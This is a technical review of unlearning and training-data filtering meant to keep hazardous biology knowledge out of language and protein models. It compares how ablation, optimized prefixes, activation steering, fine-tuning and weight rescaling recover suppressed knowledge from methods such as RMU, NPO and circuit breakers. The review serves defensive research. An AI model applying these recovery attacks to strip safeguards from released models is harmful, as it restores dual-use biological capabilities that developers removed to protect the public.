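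This was also the easiest attack for the method to resist, because the reported WMDP test used only retain-set text. The method's rationale implies that protection weakens once the attacker trains on forget-set text, which activates inputs that were inactive before. The main experiments include no attacks that leave the weights fixed. Such attacks, including ablation and optimized inputs, can't recover anything from deleted weights, but they can still draw on knowledge stored in the remaining ones.

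### When a model resists training but not ablation

Results from *Beyond Forgetting* show why fine-tuning alone is an inadequate test. Its main variants of RMU train the activation on a hazardous text towards the original activation plus a fixed vector:

$$h_\theta(x) \approx h_{\text{orig}}(x) + c\,\boldsymbol{\lambda}$$

The vector $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ is either random or the direction for a concept, such as truthfulness. The paper uses these variants to study how the choice of vector affects behaviour and does not present them as robust. They are useful here because the objective trains in the kind of change that ablation removes.

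The paper repeats the attacks of Łucki and colleagues on Zephyr-7B, which scored 63.9% on biology before unlearning:

| Added vector | No attack (%) | Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples (%) | Pruning (%) | Optimized prefix (%) | Direction ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8 | 59.0 | 57.2 | 30.1 | 62.8 |
| Truthfulness | 29.7 | 25.3 | 56.1 | 33.1 | 62.8 |
| Positive sentiment | 26.5 | 29.1 | 49.9 | 26.3 | 63.8 |
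| Refusal | 26.2 | 44.8 | 47.6 | 41.4 | 62.5 |

Ablation restored almost all of the biology knowledge in the truthfulness and sentiment variants, which would appear lost if judged only by fine-tuning on five examples. MMLU accuracy returned to within about a point of the original model's 58.4%. Ablating directions computed from biology texts even restored cybersecurity accuracy to between 40.1% and 42.3%, compared with 43.3% in the original model.

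Some of the apparent resistance to fine-tuning probably came from damage to the model. Training on the five examples lowered the truthfulness variant's MMLU score from 54.9% to 47.4%, so it seems to have harmed the model without reversing the unlearning. Training on more examples from the forget set or from neighbouring topics restored the knowledge, but training on Wikipedia text did not. The training text apparently has to be close enough to the hazardous subject to disturb whatever suppresses the knowledge, which supports reading "unrelated" narrowly in the experiments with ten examples.

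With NPO, by contrast, ten retain-set examples recovered more of the lost biology accuracy than ablation did. A developer who tested only one of these two recovery methods would overestimate the protection in both cases, and by a lot for the truthfulness variant.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

All the methods described so far edit a network that has already learned the material. Lee and colleagues (2025) question that starting point in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They took a model that had learned the unwanted material and trained it to imitate one that had never learned it. Judged by outputs alone, this is ideal unlearning, but a few steps of fine-tuning could still reverse it because the training had changed the model's behavior and left the underlying ability largely in place.

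Their remedy is distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is the unlearned model, and the student starts from random weights. If the teacher's weights still encode the Danube, but it gives "Danube" no higher probability than a model never trained on the river would, the student gets no information that singles out the right answer. Knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights without affecting its outputs is therefore not passed to the student.

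The student would learn any traces of the removed knowledge that the unlearning method leaves in the teacher's output probabilities. For example, if the teacher always answers "Rhine" but still gives "Danube" a probability of 30%, the student would learn that "Danube" is a strong candidate.

Training a student from random weights also takes a large share of the compute needed to train a new model. As a compromise, Lee and colleagues start the student as a copy of the teacher with its weights partly replaced by noise. More noise makes the student more robust but requires more training to repair its general abilities. They measured robustness by how hard it was to relearn the material through fine-tuning. A student that began from random weights and never received the facts should also withstand ablation and optimized inputs, because its weights would hold nothing to recover. A partly noised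 copy retains some of the old network, and how much a fixed-weight attack could extract from it remains to be measured.

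## Models trained without the hazardous material

Data filtering removes hazardous material before training starts, so no version of the model is trained on it. Distillation, by contrast, needs a teacher model that has already learned the material. In the main test of data filtering, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on the same text without documents about dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

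### How the filter works

The filter starts with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. O'Brien and colleagues built the list by having a language model extract terms from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. They kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances across the forget set and a set of general biology papers. A document with fewer than two of the terms passes without further review. About 92% of the web documents passed this way.

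The other documents can go to a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a text is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 documents. These included forget-set papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because web pages rarely look like journal papers. They removed any document to which the classifier gave a probability of about 1% or more. Building and running the filter took less than 1% of the compute needed to train one model.

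Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text with much more science. The strong filter removed every document with two blocked terms, or 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of those in the second phase. The weak filter did the same for the web text but used the classifier in the second phase, where it removed 5.0% of documents. The filtered models were trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, and the training set-up was otherwise identical.

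A much narrower version of the filter removed only documents that the classifier rated as more likely hazardous than not. These made up 0.9% of the web text and 2.0% of the second-phase data. On the stricter of the two multiple-choice sets described below, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.0%, compared with 34.0% under the weak filter. So the model seems to have learned a good deal of the relevant biology from documents that the classifier rated as probably harmless.

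### Scores before any attack

Many WMDP-Bio questions can be answered without reading the question. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three larger models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone, leaving a robust set of 868. They also ran a cloze test on 1,076 questions, scoring the text of each option separately so that the model never saw the options together.

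EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page on which the research group published the models, lists these accuracies in per cent:

| Version of the 6.9B model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Unfiltered + circuit breakers | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 | 54.1 |
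| Unfiltered + circuit breakers and latent adversarial training | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 | 56.4 |
| Weak filter + circuit breakers | 25.5 | 26.8 | 41.5 | 56.5 |

Filtering reduced general ability little, if at all. The weak filter raised the average score, but nearly all of the gain came from one test of predicting the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's score on that test fell from 63% to 47% during the second training phase, so the gain probably means little.

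On the cloze test, both filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, the weak-filter model scored 34.0%, which is about six standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing and halfway to the unfiltered model's 43.0%. Its score above 25% could come from hazardous text the filter missed, from reasoning with ordinary biology, or from clues in the answer options that remain in the stricter question set. Unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap between the two models. When the researchers trained both on about 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents, each gained about two points and the gap remained.

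Circuit breakers, which scramble a trained model's activations on hazardous text, brought the multiple-choice score lower than filtering did, even though the scrambled model had learned the material and the filtered one had not. This makes sense because a filtered model can still process the question and make an educated guess, which scrambling prevents. On the full benchmark, which includes the guessable questions, the filtered models scored 40% and 41%, well above the 29.9% of the RMU version of Zephyr-7B. The two base models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a score close to 25% may indicate that a model's knowledge has been suppressed rather than that it was never there.

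### Attacks on the input and the activations

O'Brien and colleagues tried two attacks on the input. The first put 16 sample questions with their answers before each test question. The filtered models resisted this better than the unfiltered model but less well than the circuit-broken ones. The second added a universal prefix, optimized on 32 questions that the researchers left out of the scoring. The filtered models resisted this attack better on average than the circuit-broken ones. They held up best on the cloze test under both attacks.

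The attack on activations also used 32 held-out questions. It optimized vectors to add to the activations of a prompt, at depths from the first layer to nearly the last. It failed on the cloze test. On multiple choice, it was "surprisingly effective" against the filtered models, and the model with both circuit breakers and latent adversarial training resisted it better.

The cloze result supports the researchers' suspicion that the vectors gave the model general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, since recovered biology knowledge should help in either format. But a small recovery could go unnoticed on the cloze test, because even the unfiltered model scores only 11 points above guessing on it, compared with 18 on multiple choice.

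The paper does not include direction ablation. Ablation seems unlikely to work on a filtered model, because filtering adds no noise vector or other shift for an attacker to subtract. An attacker could still try to strengthen whatever related biology the model knows, but the optimized vectors could already have done roughly that.

Together these are the most direct tests of whether a fixed-weight attack can draw hazardous answers from a model that was never trained on the material. The results favour filtering the training data, with some reservations. The prefix search was short, and the design of a search can matter a lot, as described in the section on text prefixes. The researchers also say that better attacks might elicit more.

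### Fine-tuning on the missing papers

An attacker who can change the weights can also teach the model what the filter kept out. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on two passes through the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The longest comparable attack they found in earlier work took 3,000 steps.

The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little of this training. The filtered models improved too, but O'Brien and colleagues report that they ended noticeably below the unfiltered one. The attack was hard to resist because the benchmark's questions came from the same papers used for training. When the researchers instead trained on 80,000 of the documents their filter had removed, accuracy rose less for the same number of tokens.

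Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles is a better test of what the weights held beforehand, because the articles contain hardly any of the tested biology. It quickly raised the circuit-broken models' scores but did not change those of the filtered models.

Teaching the model falsehoods, in addition to leaving out the hazardous material, did not help. The researchers had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong facts and mixed the results into the second training phase. This slightly slowed later learning as measured by multiple-choice questions, but it often raised scores on the other measures.

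O'Brien and colleagues call their result resistance rather than robustness because they expect that enough good data would overcome it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker could reverse the filter for less than $100 in computing costs. That estimate may be too low for a full reversal, since the filtered models were still behind after the longest attack, and it assumes that the attacker has the papers. O'Brien's team believe that collecting them is the real obstacle, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

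### A dispute over the fine-tuning result

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that this resistance is an artefact of how the weights happen to be scaled. A transformer decides how much attention one token pays to another from the dot product of two vectors, a query and a key, which it computes with matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Multiplying one matrix by a number and dividing the other by it leaves every dot product as it was:

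$$(\alpha W_Q\,\mathbf{x})\cdot(\alpha^{-1}W_K\,\mathbf{y}) = (W_Q\,\mathbf{x})\cdot(W_K\,\mathbf{y})$$

The model gives exactly the same outputs as before, but gradient descent now changes them at a different speed. Suppose a toy model multiplies two weights, $a$ and $b$. One small step of gradient descent changes the product by an amount proportional to $a^2 + b^2$. With $a = b = 1$, this factor is 2. With $a = 4$ and $b = 1/4$, the product is still 1, but the factor is about 16, so the model learns about eight times as fast.

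They applied this to the strong-filter and unfiltered models and fine-tuned them on WMDP-Bio questions for about 300 updates, three times each. These are the average accuracies in per cent on the questions used for training and on others:

| Version | Training questions | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
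| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5 | 42.7 |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that, after accounting for scaling, filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance. The experiment shows that an attacker can speed up relearning with little effort, but the data do not support so strong a conclusion. Accuracy on the training questions mostly measures how fast a model memorizes answers that the attacker supplies, so equal scores there are weak evidence about prior knowledge. On unseen questions, the faster filtered model was still six points behind, although variation between runs could explain that gap. The main comparison also speeds up only the filtered model, and an attacker could presumably rescale an unfiltered one too.

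The dispute does not affect attacks that leave the weights fixed, because rescaling does not change the model's outputs. Rosati and colleagues claim that a model can quickly acquire information it lacks, but they do not deny that filtering keeps information out.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

A model can still use a fact it never learned in training if the fact is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of forget-set papers, then tested the filtered models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it.

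Anyone who can type a prompt can give the model the missing material that way. This leaves the weights unchanged and recovers nothing from them, so the user must already have the right document or a search tool that can find it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a person could read the document without the model's help. Their argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so when the hard part is understanding or combining many papers, where a capable model might help a great deal.

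Filtered models with added circuit breakers resisted answering from the abstract. But fine-tuning removes circuit breakers, and no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions accompanied by the abstract. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly ranks filtering among the most durable defences available for open-weight models, but advises against relying on it alone because users can supply the missing information.

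### What the filter misses and what it costs

In tests on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of those with the unwanted knowledge. The 2% it missed can matter because web text is repetitive. If 500 documents mention a fact, a filter that catches 98% of them leaves about ten, and whether ten are enough to learn from depends on the model. The documents a filter misses are also likely to be unusual. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a classifier trained mostly on scientific papers may struggle with other kinds of text, and their models and data were in English.

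The blocklist also removes a lot of harmless text. Only 44% of the test documents it flagged contained the unwanted knowledge, and its terms include "bioinformatics" and "immunodeficient mice". The test set contained many borderline cases, so the figure for ordinary web text could be very different. Filtering hardly lowered general test scores, but a model for medical researchers might lose more useful knowledge than those tests can detect.

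The researchers built the filter's blocklist from the papers behind WMDP's questions, so the scores probably show filtering at its best. A developer trying to keep out a less clearly defined subject would have no such list.

The results may not hold at larger scale. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with much more training, scored 72.4%. The unfiltered model therefore did not have much hazardous knowledge to remove. A larger model might infer more from the biology that remains in its training data, though filtering would also remove more knowledge.

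Filtering training data seems to work better for facts than for general tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues attacked small models that another team had trained without toxic text. These models were only slightly harder to make toxic by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones, and easier to make toxic with example prompts. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies. That would make offensive cybersecurity harder to filter out than virology, since much of it overlaps with ordinary programming, but their experiments on hazardous knowledge cover only biology.

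Filtering adds little to the cost of training a new model, but a developer who has already trained one would have to start again. Training one of these 6.9-billion-weight models took about five days on 128 high-end processors, and the computing contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000. Current frontier models cost far more to train. If experts identify a new hazard after training, the developer has to choose between another full run and unlearning.

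### Filtering tokens and confining knowledge

Removing whole documents also discards harmless text when only a few sentences are hazardous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that removes individual tokens instead. For example, a toy filter might remove "Danube" from a travel guide to Vienna and keep the rest. The paper reports a better trade-off than document filtering between removing unwanted knowledge and keeping other abilities. It also reports that the method becomes more effective as models get larger, works with imperfect labels and is robust to adversarial fine-tuning.

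A model can still infer knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. For example, a model that reads about a river joining Vienna, Budapest and Belgrade learns most of what matters about the Danube except its name. The paper itself calls filtering a blunt instrument, because its classifier detects tokens related to a subject without distinguishing the ones that build a dangerous capability.

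A different approach lets the model read everything but controls where it stores what it learns. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by masking the updates during training:

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\,m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\theta_j}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is one weight, $\eta$ is the step size and $m_j(x)$ is a mask that depends on the text $x$. For hazardous text, the developer sets the mask to zero everywhere except in a designated group of weights. The hazardous knowledge should then collect in that group, which the developer deletes before publishing the model.

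*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) develops this into Selective Gradient Masking and tests it on a synthetic two-language dataset and on removing biology learned from Wikipedia. In both tests, the method gave a better trade-off than data filtering but used compute less efficiently. The difference matters most when labels are wrong. If a filter misses a hazardous document, the whole model can learn from it, but in the paper's tests very little knowledge from unlabelled documents reached the weights that remain. This is probably because the designated weights already predict such text well, leaving the others little to learn from it.

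If the routing works, the published weights lack the hazardous knowledge in much the same sense as a filtered model's do. An attacker cannot use ablation or prompting to exploit the removed weights, because they are not in the file. The small leakage could remain, as could whatever the permitted text implies. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the developer can also keep a complete copy for trusted users. With filtering, producing that copy would require a second training run.

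*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with active suppression by training on filtered text and regularly interleaving gradient ascent steps that make the unwanted text less likely. For a model with one billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as with filtering alone to bring predictions of such text to the unfiltered level. However, training still exposes the model to the unwanted text, and slow relearning does not establish that the weights hold no trace of it. Fixed-weight attacks would therefore be a more informative test here than for a purely filtered model.

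### What developers report

Several companies, including OpenAI for its open-weight gpt-oss models, have said they filter hazardous text from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no developer had described its filtering method, said how much text it removed, or measured the effect on the model's capabilities. Without an unfiltered version for comparison, outsiders cannot tell whether such a model lacks the hazardous knowledge, infers it, or refuses to output it.

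A developer's statement that it filtered its training data is weak evidence that the model lacks hazardous knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as examples of production models whose developers filter their data, but that filtering left in most of the knowledge tested by the robust WMDP-Bio questions. On those questions, O'Brien and colleagues measured 64.6% accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 53.7% for the four-billion-weight Gemma 3 chat model, compared with 43.2% for their own unfiltered model.

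### Biological models

Developers have also filtered the training data of biological AI models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals, plants and fungi), and many viral proteins were left out of the training data for ESM3-open, a protein model.

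*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) sets out tests for whether such exclusions work, using Evo 2. One test fine-tunes the model on the excluded kind of sequence and checks whether the gain extends to other viruses. Others train simple probes on the model's hidden layers, before and after fine-tuning, to predict properties of viruses. A probe that works before fine-tuning is the result closest to a fixed-weight attack, because the model's weights have not changed. Such a probe could work even if no viral data slipped through the filter. Viruses use the same genetic code and chemistry as their hosts, so features learned from other organisms may carry over, and the probe also learns something from its labelled examples.

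Maiwald and colleagues describe another experiment, in which fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral genomes excluded from its training data improved some dual-use abilities. They note that without an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, no one can say how much ability the filter had removed. They therefore trained their own protein models, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on data with and without viral proteins.

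In one test, models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the score was the ranking's correlation with laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, the score rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest model without filtering, and by 0.071 with filtering. The filtered models therefore improved about 36% as much, although they saw no sequences labelled as viral. The uncertainty in that figure is wide (13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, they improved almost as much as the unfiltered models. Filtering therefore reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, though the filtered models still improved with size.

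Retroviruses accounted for most of the losses, and two other virus families showed almost none. Another test used probes on the frozen models to predict which parts of a protein touch each other. In the largest model, filtering lowered the precision of these predictions for viral proteins by only 2.8 percentage points. Much of what the models can do with viral proteins evidently comes from biology that viruses share with other organisms.

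Fine-tuning on the excluded sequences then restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost $47 to $79. The model learned from data that the filter had removed and the attacker supplied, so the recovery is no evidence that the knowledge had been in the weights. But it weakens the argument that obtaining the data would be the main obstacle. The excluded proteins came from a public database that already labels which entries are viral, so an attacker would not need experts to assemble a collection of papers.

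## Whether absence is the only defence that holds

When fine-tuning restored what the filtered protein models lacked, the attacker had to supply the missing data. This fits a more general argument that only capability absence protects an open-weight model from white-box inference-time attacks:

1. A model with fixed weights can output only what its weights encode, what the attacker supplies, and what follows from the two together.
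2. If the weights do not encode some piece of knowledge, controlling inference cannot restore it.
3. If the weights do encode it and the model only suppresses it, the suppression works through activations, which the attacker can rewrite.

If all three steps hold, a developer who publishes weights must make sure they do not contain the hazardous knowledge. Each step needs some qualification.

### What fixed weights can reveal

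The first two steps have an exact version, which builds on the definition of removal that Deeb and Roger use. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question and $\theta'$ the published weights. Let $A$ be everything the attacker adds while running the model, such as text, vectors or directions to ablate, and let $O$ be the output. The model computes $O$ from $\theta'$ and $A$, with some random sampling, so the output cannot carry more information about the answer than those two do:

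$$I(O;Y) \le I(\theta';Y) + I(A;Y \mid \theta')$$

The first term on the right measures what the weights reveal about the answer. The second measures what the attacker's contribution adds for someone who already has the weights. An attacker who works only from the weights, for instance by optimizing a prefix against them, adds no information about the answer, so the second term is zero. Suppose the question is whether an invented novelist was born in 1948 or 1949, with both years equally likely. If both terms are zero, no attack of this kind can have an expected accuracy above 50%.

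This guarantee is narrow because Deeb and Roger apply their definition only to facts that are practically impossible to guess, and a lot of hazardous knowledge can be inferred from ordinary science.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) sets a stricter standard for facts that follow from others. If $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of facts a model knows, $U$ the set it unlearns and $\mathcal{R}$ a set of logical rules, then nobody should be able to deduce the target fact $k$ from what is left:

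$$k \notin \text{Deductions}_{\mathcal{R}}\left(\mathcal{K} \setminus U\right)$$

Unlearning might remove the fact that Maria is Tom's grandmother from a model but leave the facts that Maria is Paul's mother and Paul is Tom's father. The removed fact can still be deduced unless at least one of the other two is removed as well. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes working backwards from the target fact to find which supporting facts to remove. This is manageable in a family tree, but in virology many of the supporting facts are ordinary biology that the developer wants to keep.

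### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that a user can reintroduce removed knowledge by describing it in the prompt, and that this works even on a model that never trained on it.

In their example, a model has six basic concepts: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. It defines a cat by its ears, eyes and tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. Even a developer who removes "tiger" completely has to leave "big" and "striped" in place, because the model needs them to reason about zebras. A user can then restore the model's ability to reason about tigers by typing that a tiger is a big striped cat.

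The second term in the inequality can be large even when the attacker's text reveals little by itself. For example, the definition of a tiger is useful only to a reader who already knows what cats and stripes are.

The paper reports no experiments, but the filtered models' success when given abstracts in the prompt supports its main claim. The problem is more serious when the user has to supply less information. A one-sentence definition is easy to supply, but a user who can paste in a complete procedure already has the hazardous knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues add that it is hard to predict what can be concluded from a set of harmless facts, so a developer cannot easily tell how much a user would need to supply.

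They conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. As with ECO, that works only for a hosted model. They also consider teaching the model that a subject is off limits, which amounts to training it to refuse, but warn that a malicious user can learn from a refusal which recipes are dangerous.

So absence prevents recovery, but it does not prevent misuse by someone who can supply the missing piece.

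### Whether an attack that exists can be found

The third step is true in an almost trivial sense. Someone who can set the last layer's activations to any value can make any model output "Danube", even one trained on no text about Vienna. Being able to rewrite activations therefore doesn't show that suppressed knowledge is recoverable, because the attacker has to find the right change without already knowing the answer.

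RMU is easy to reverse because its noise points in much the same direction for every hazardous text. Other edits could be far harder to reverse. In an extreme case, a developer could encrypt the hazardous answers, store the result among the weights and destroy the key. The weights would still encode the answers by Deeb and Roger's definition, since someone with unlimited computing power could try every key, but no real attacker could read them. Hazardous knowledge therefore does not strictly have to be absent from the weights to be protected.

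RMU and NPO have no such key. The weights that suppress the knowledge are in the same file as the weights that store it, and an attacker can study both for as long as they like. This is a good reason to expect attacks to improve, though it does not prove that every method has an attack that needs few resources.

### Three meanings of absence

Researchers who claim that knowledge is absent from a model may mean three different things, and each calls for different evidence.

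The definition inherited from privacy law is that nobody could distinguish the model from one never trained on the data. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes the usual formal version, borrowed from differential privacy. For every set of possible models $S$,

$$\Pr[U(\theta) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_r \in S] + \delta$$

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. Here $U(\theta)$ is the unlearned model, $\theta_r$ is one retrained without the forget set, and small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that the two are nearly indistinguishable. Most algorithms that come with a proof of this property require a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl. The loss of a transformer is not convex.

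Testing directly whether an unlearned model matches one retrained without the removed data requires the retrained model, so researchers can do it only on small benchmarks such as TOFU. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on this comparison "generally not auditable" and replaces the missing model with a statistical test on outputs. That test helps a regulator who sees only outputs, but it does not cover an attacker who edits activations.

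Examining the weights also can't prove that a model was never trained on particular data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different training data can lead to practically the same weights. They replaced batches of training examples with others that produced nearly identical updates, so a dishonest developer could leave a model unchanged and claim it had never used the deleted data. They conclude that an auditor can check only the procedure that produced a model. The result is more damaging for privacy than for biosecurity, because the same weights are equally dangerous whether or not the hazardous papers were used in training.

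Some unlearning methods cannot reliably match a retrained model even in theory. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied methods that use only gradients from the forget set, such as gradient ascent and plain NPO. They considered two linear models trained on the same datasets in opposite orders. If the weights differ by $\Delta\theta_0$ at the start, then after $t$ steps of gradient ascent they differ by

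$$\Delta\theta_t = (I + M)^t\,\Delta\theta_0$$

where $M$ depends on the forget set and the step size. In one dimension, with $M$ = 0.1, a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps. The two models drift apart, so at most one of them can stay close to the retrained model.

The researchers saw similar divergence in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets in different orders, then made it unlearn one that taught refusals. When they applied NPO to an eight-billion-weight Llama model, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 2.2 to 3.4 if that dataset had come earlier in training, but by only 0.7 if it had come last. The theory does not cover methods that also train on a retain set, such as RMU and the version of NPO that Łucki's team attacked.

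A more practical definition of absence is that no known attack recovers the knowledge. Doshi and Stickland require that no strategy of any kind recover it, but researchers can test only the attacks they have thought of. Jang and colleagues describe RMU's unlearning as robust based on prompt attacks, but ablation fully reversed the unlearning on biology.

Testing a model only against the strongest attack can miss weaknesses that other attacks expose. Feng and colleagues treat fine-tuning as an upper bound on what other attacks can recover, because it gives the attacker the most freedom, but this bound does not always hold. The variant of RMU that used a truthfulness vector withstood fine-tuning on five examples, but ablation undid nearly all of its unlearning. Pal also found that a model's resistance to relearning on the forgotten subject can differ a lot from its resistance to fine-tuning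 on other subjects. Developers therefore need to run several kinds of attack and report which ones they ran.

The strictest meaning of absence is that the weights do not encode the knowledge, or $I(\theta';Y) = 0$. Tests can refute this but not confirm it, since an attack may also fail because the knowledge is present but well hidden.

The training record can support a claim of absence in this sense. If no training text contained or implied the answer, the weights cannot depend on it, regardless of what attacks are invented later. Data filtering gives developers this kind of evidence, subject to whatever the filter missed, but unlearning cannot, because it starts from a model that was trained on the material. Outsiders still have to trust the record, and Thudi and colleagues show how someone might fake one.

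### Shallow refusal and deep unlearning

Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods "are not different from safety training", because the same kinds of attack undo both. The conclusion is fair for RMU, and perhaps generous, since ablation and brief fine-tuning recovered more hazardous knowledge from the RMU model than from the model trained only to refuse. It is too strong for NPO, which resisted every attack in their main comparison better than the refusal-trained model did.

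One of RMU's developers gave the opposing view in the discussion under *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, the 2024 post by Arditi and Chughtai that reported the informal single-direction attack on RMU. He replied that the RMU paper had mostly considered a company that lets customers fine-tune a model through its servers and can apply unlearning after the fine-tuning. He was no longer sure whether to classify RMU as unlearning or as robust refusal.

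One of the post's authors then distinguished shallow defences from deep ones. He thinks of refusal as an implicit classifier in front of the model, which is shallow because the capability remains underneath and a jailbreak only has to get past the classifier. He considers unlearning and circuit breaking deep because they are meant to interfere with the model's ability to produce the harmful content. He added that this was his own view and might not be the consensus.

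The distinction describes the methods' aims better than their results. RMU also starts with something like a classifier, since it floods the residual stream only after a word that signals a hazardous topic. Interfering with a model's answers also does not necessarily remove the knowledge behind them. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* gives a harmless example using a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into more interpretable features. Suppressing a single French feature in Google's Gemma 3 stopped the model from writing French, but it still understood the language and kept its general reasoning ability.

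### Partial recovery from NPO

NPO is the hardest case for the argument. Ablation and prefixes recovered a little under half of the biology accuracy that NPO had removed from Zephyr-7B. This could be because NPO erased about half of the knowledge, or because it erased none and the attacks were weak.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes distinguishing a latent capability from an absent one by measuring how many bits of task-relevant information fine-tuning has to store in the weights. Drawing out a latent capability should take far fewer bits than teaching a new one.

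There is decent evidence that most of the knowledge survived NPO. Training on 1,000 retain-set texts, which exclude the tested topics, restored the model's original accuracy. But this doesn't show that an attacker could have reached the knowledge without changing the weights.

Suppose the original model scores "Danube" four points above "Rhine" for the question about Vienna. Training might leave that gap intact in the middle layers and cancel it near the output. An attacker who finds the cancelling step can remove it and get the whole gap back. Training might instead shrink the gap to 0.2, so that a slight preference for one answer letter outweighs it. The attacker then has no cancelling step to remove. The weights still weakly encode the right answer, and a little general training might strengthen it, but an attacker who controls only inference could have great difficulty using it.

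If NPO works in the second way, the third step of the argument fails, because knowledge can be present in the weights and still be out of reach for fixed-weight attacks. The later prefix search by Diamant and colleagues, which recovered more than 60% from two other NPO models, suggests that weak attacks explain at least part of the shortfall. I suspect both explanations are partly right, but we can't tell from the published experiments how much each contributes. Running stronger attacks on the same NPO model, alongside a version of Zephyr-7B never trained on the biology, would give a better estimate.

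### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker can get past it. Henderson and colleagues (2023) made this case in *Self-Destructing Models*, which aims to make harmful uses harder and more expensive. If restoring a model's knowledge takes more money and skill than finding the same facts elsewhere, the model adds little to the danger.

Deeb and Roger distinguish between whether information is still in the weights and whether someone can easily make the model useful again. These questions need separate tests. Researchers often answer the second by counting the fine-tuning steps needed to restore accuracy. Deeb and Roger point out that this count has no reliable baseline as a measure of removal, and that some methods are designed specifically to slow fine-tuning. A model that never learned the material would provide a baseline.

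By this standard, RMU offers little protection in an open-weight model. The ablation attack needs no gradients, and Łucki and colleagues have published their code. The cost also falls quickly as more people use the result. If finding an attack costs $C$ and applying it costs $c$, then $N$ users who share it pay on average

$$\frac{C}{N} + c$$

One skilled person can do the search and release an edited copy of the weights, after which $c$ is little more than what it takes to download that copy. A defence that stops only novices therefore lasts until someone capable decides to help them. A hosted model is easier to defend because the company can notice repeated attempts and withdraw access.

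Against an attacker who can also train the model, even filtering works by increasing the amount of training needed to recover the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards consistently failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps, whereas filtering partly held up for about 10,000. That is a large increase, but an attacker who has the papers needs to do the training only once.
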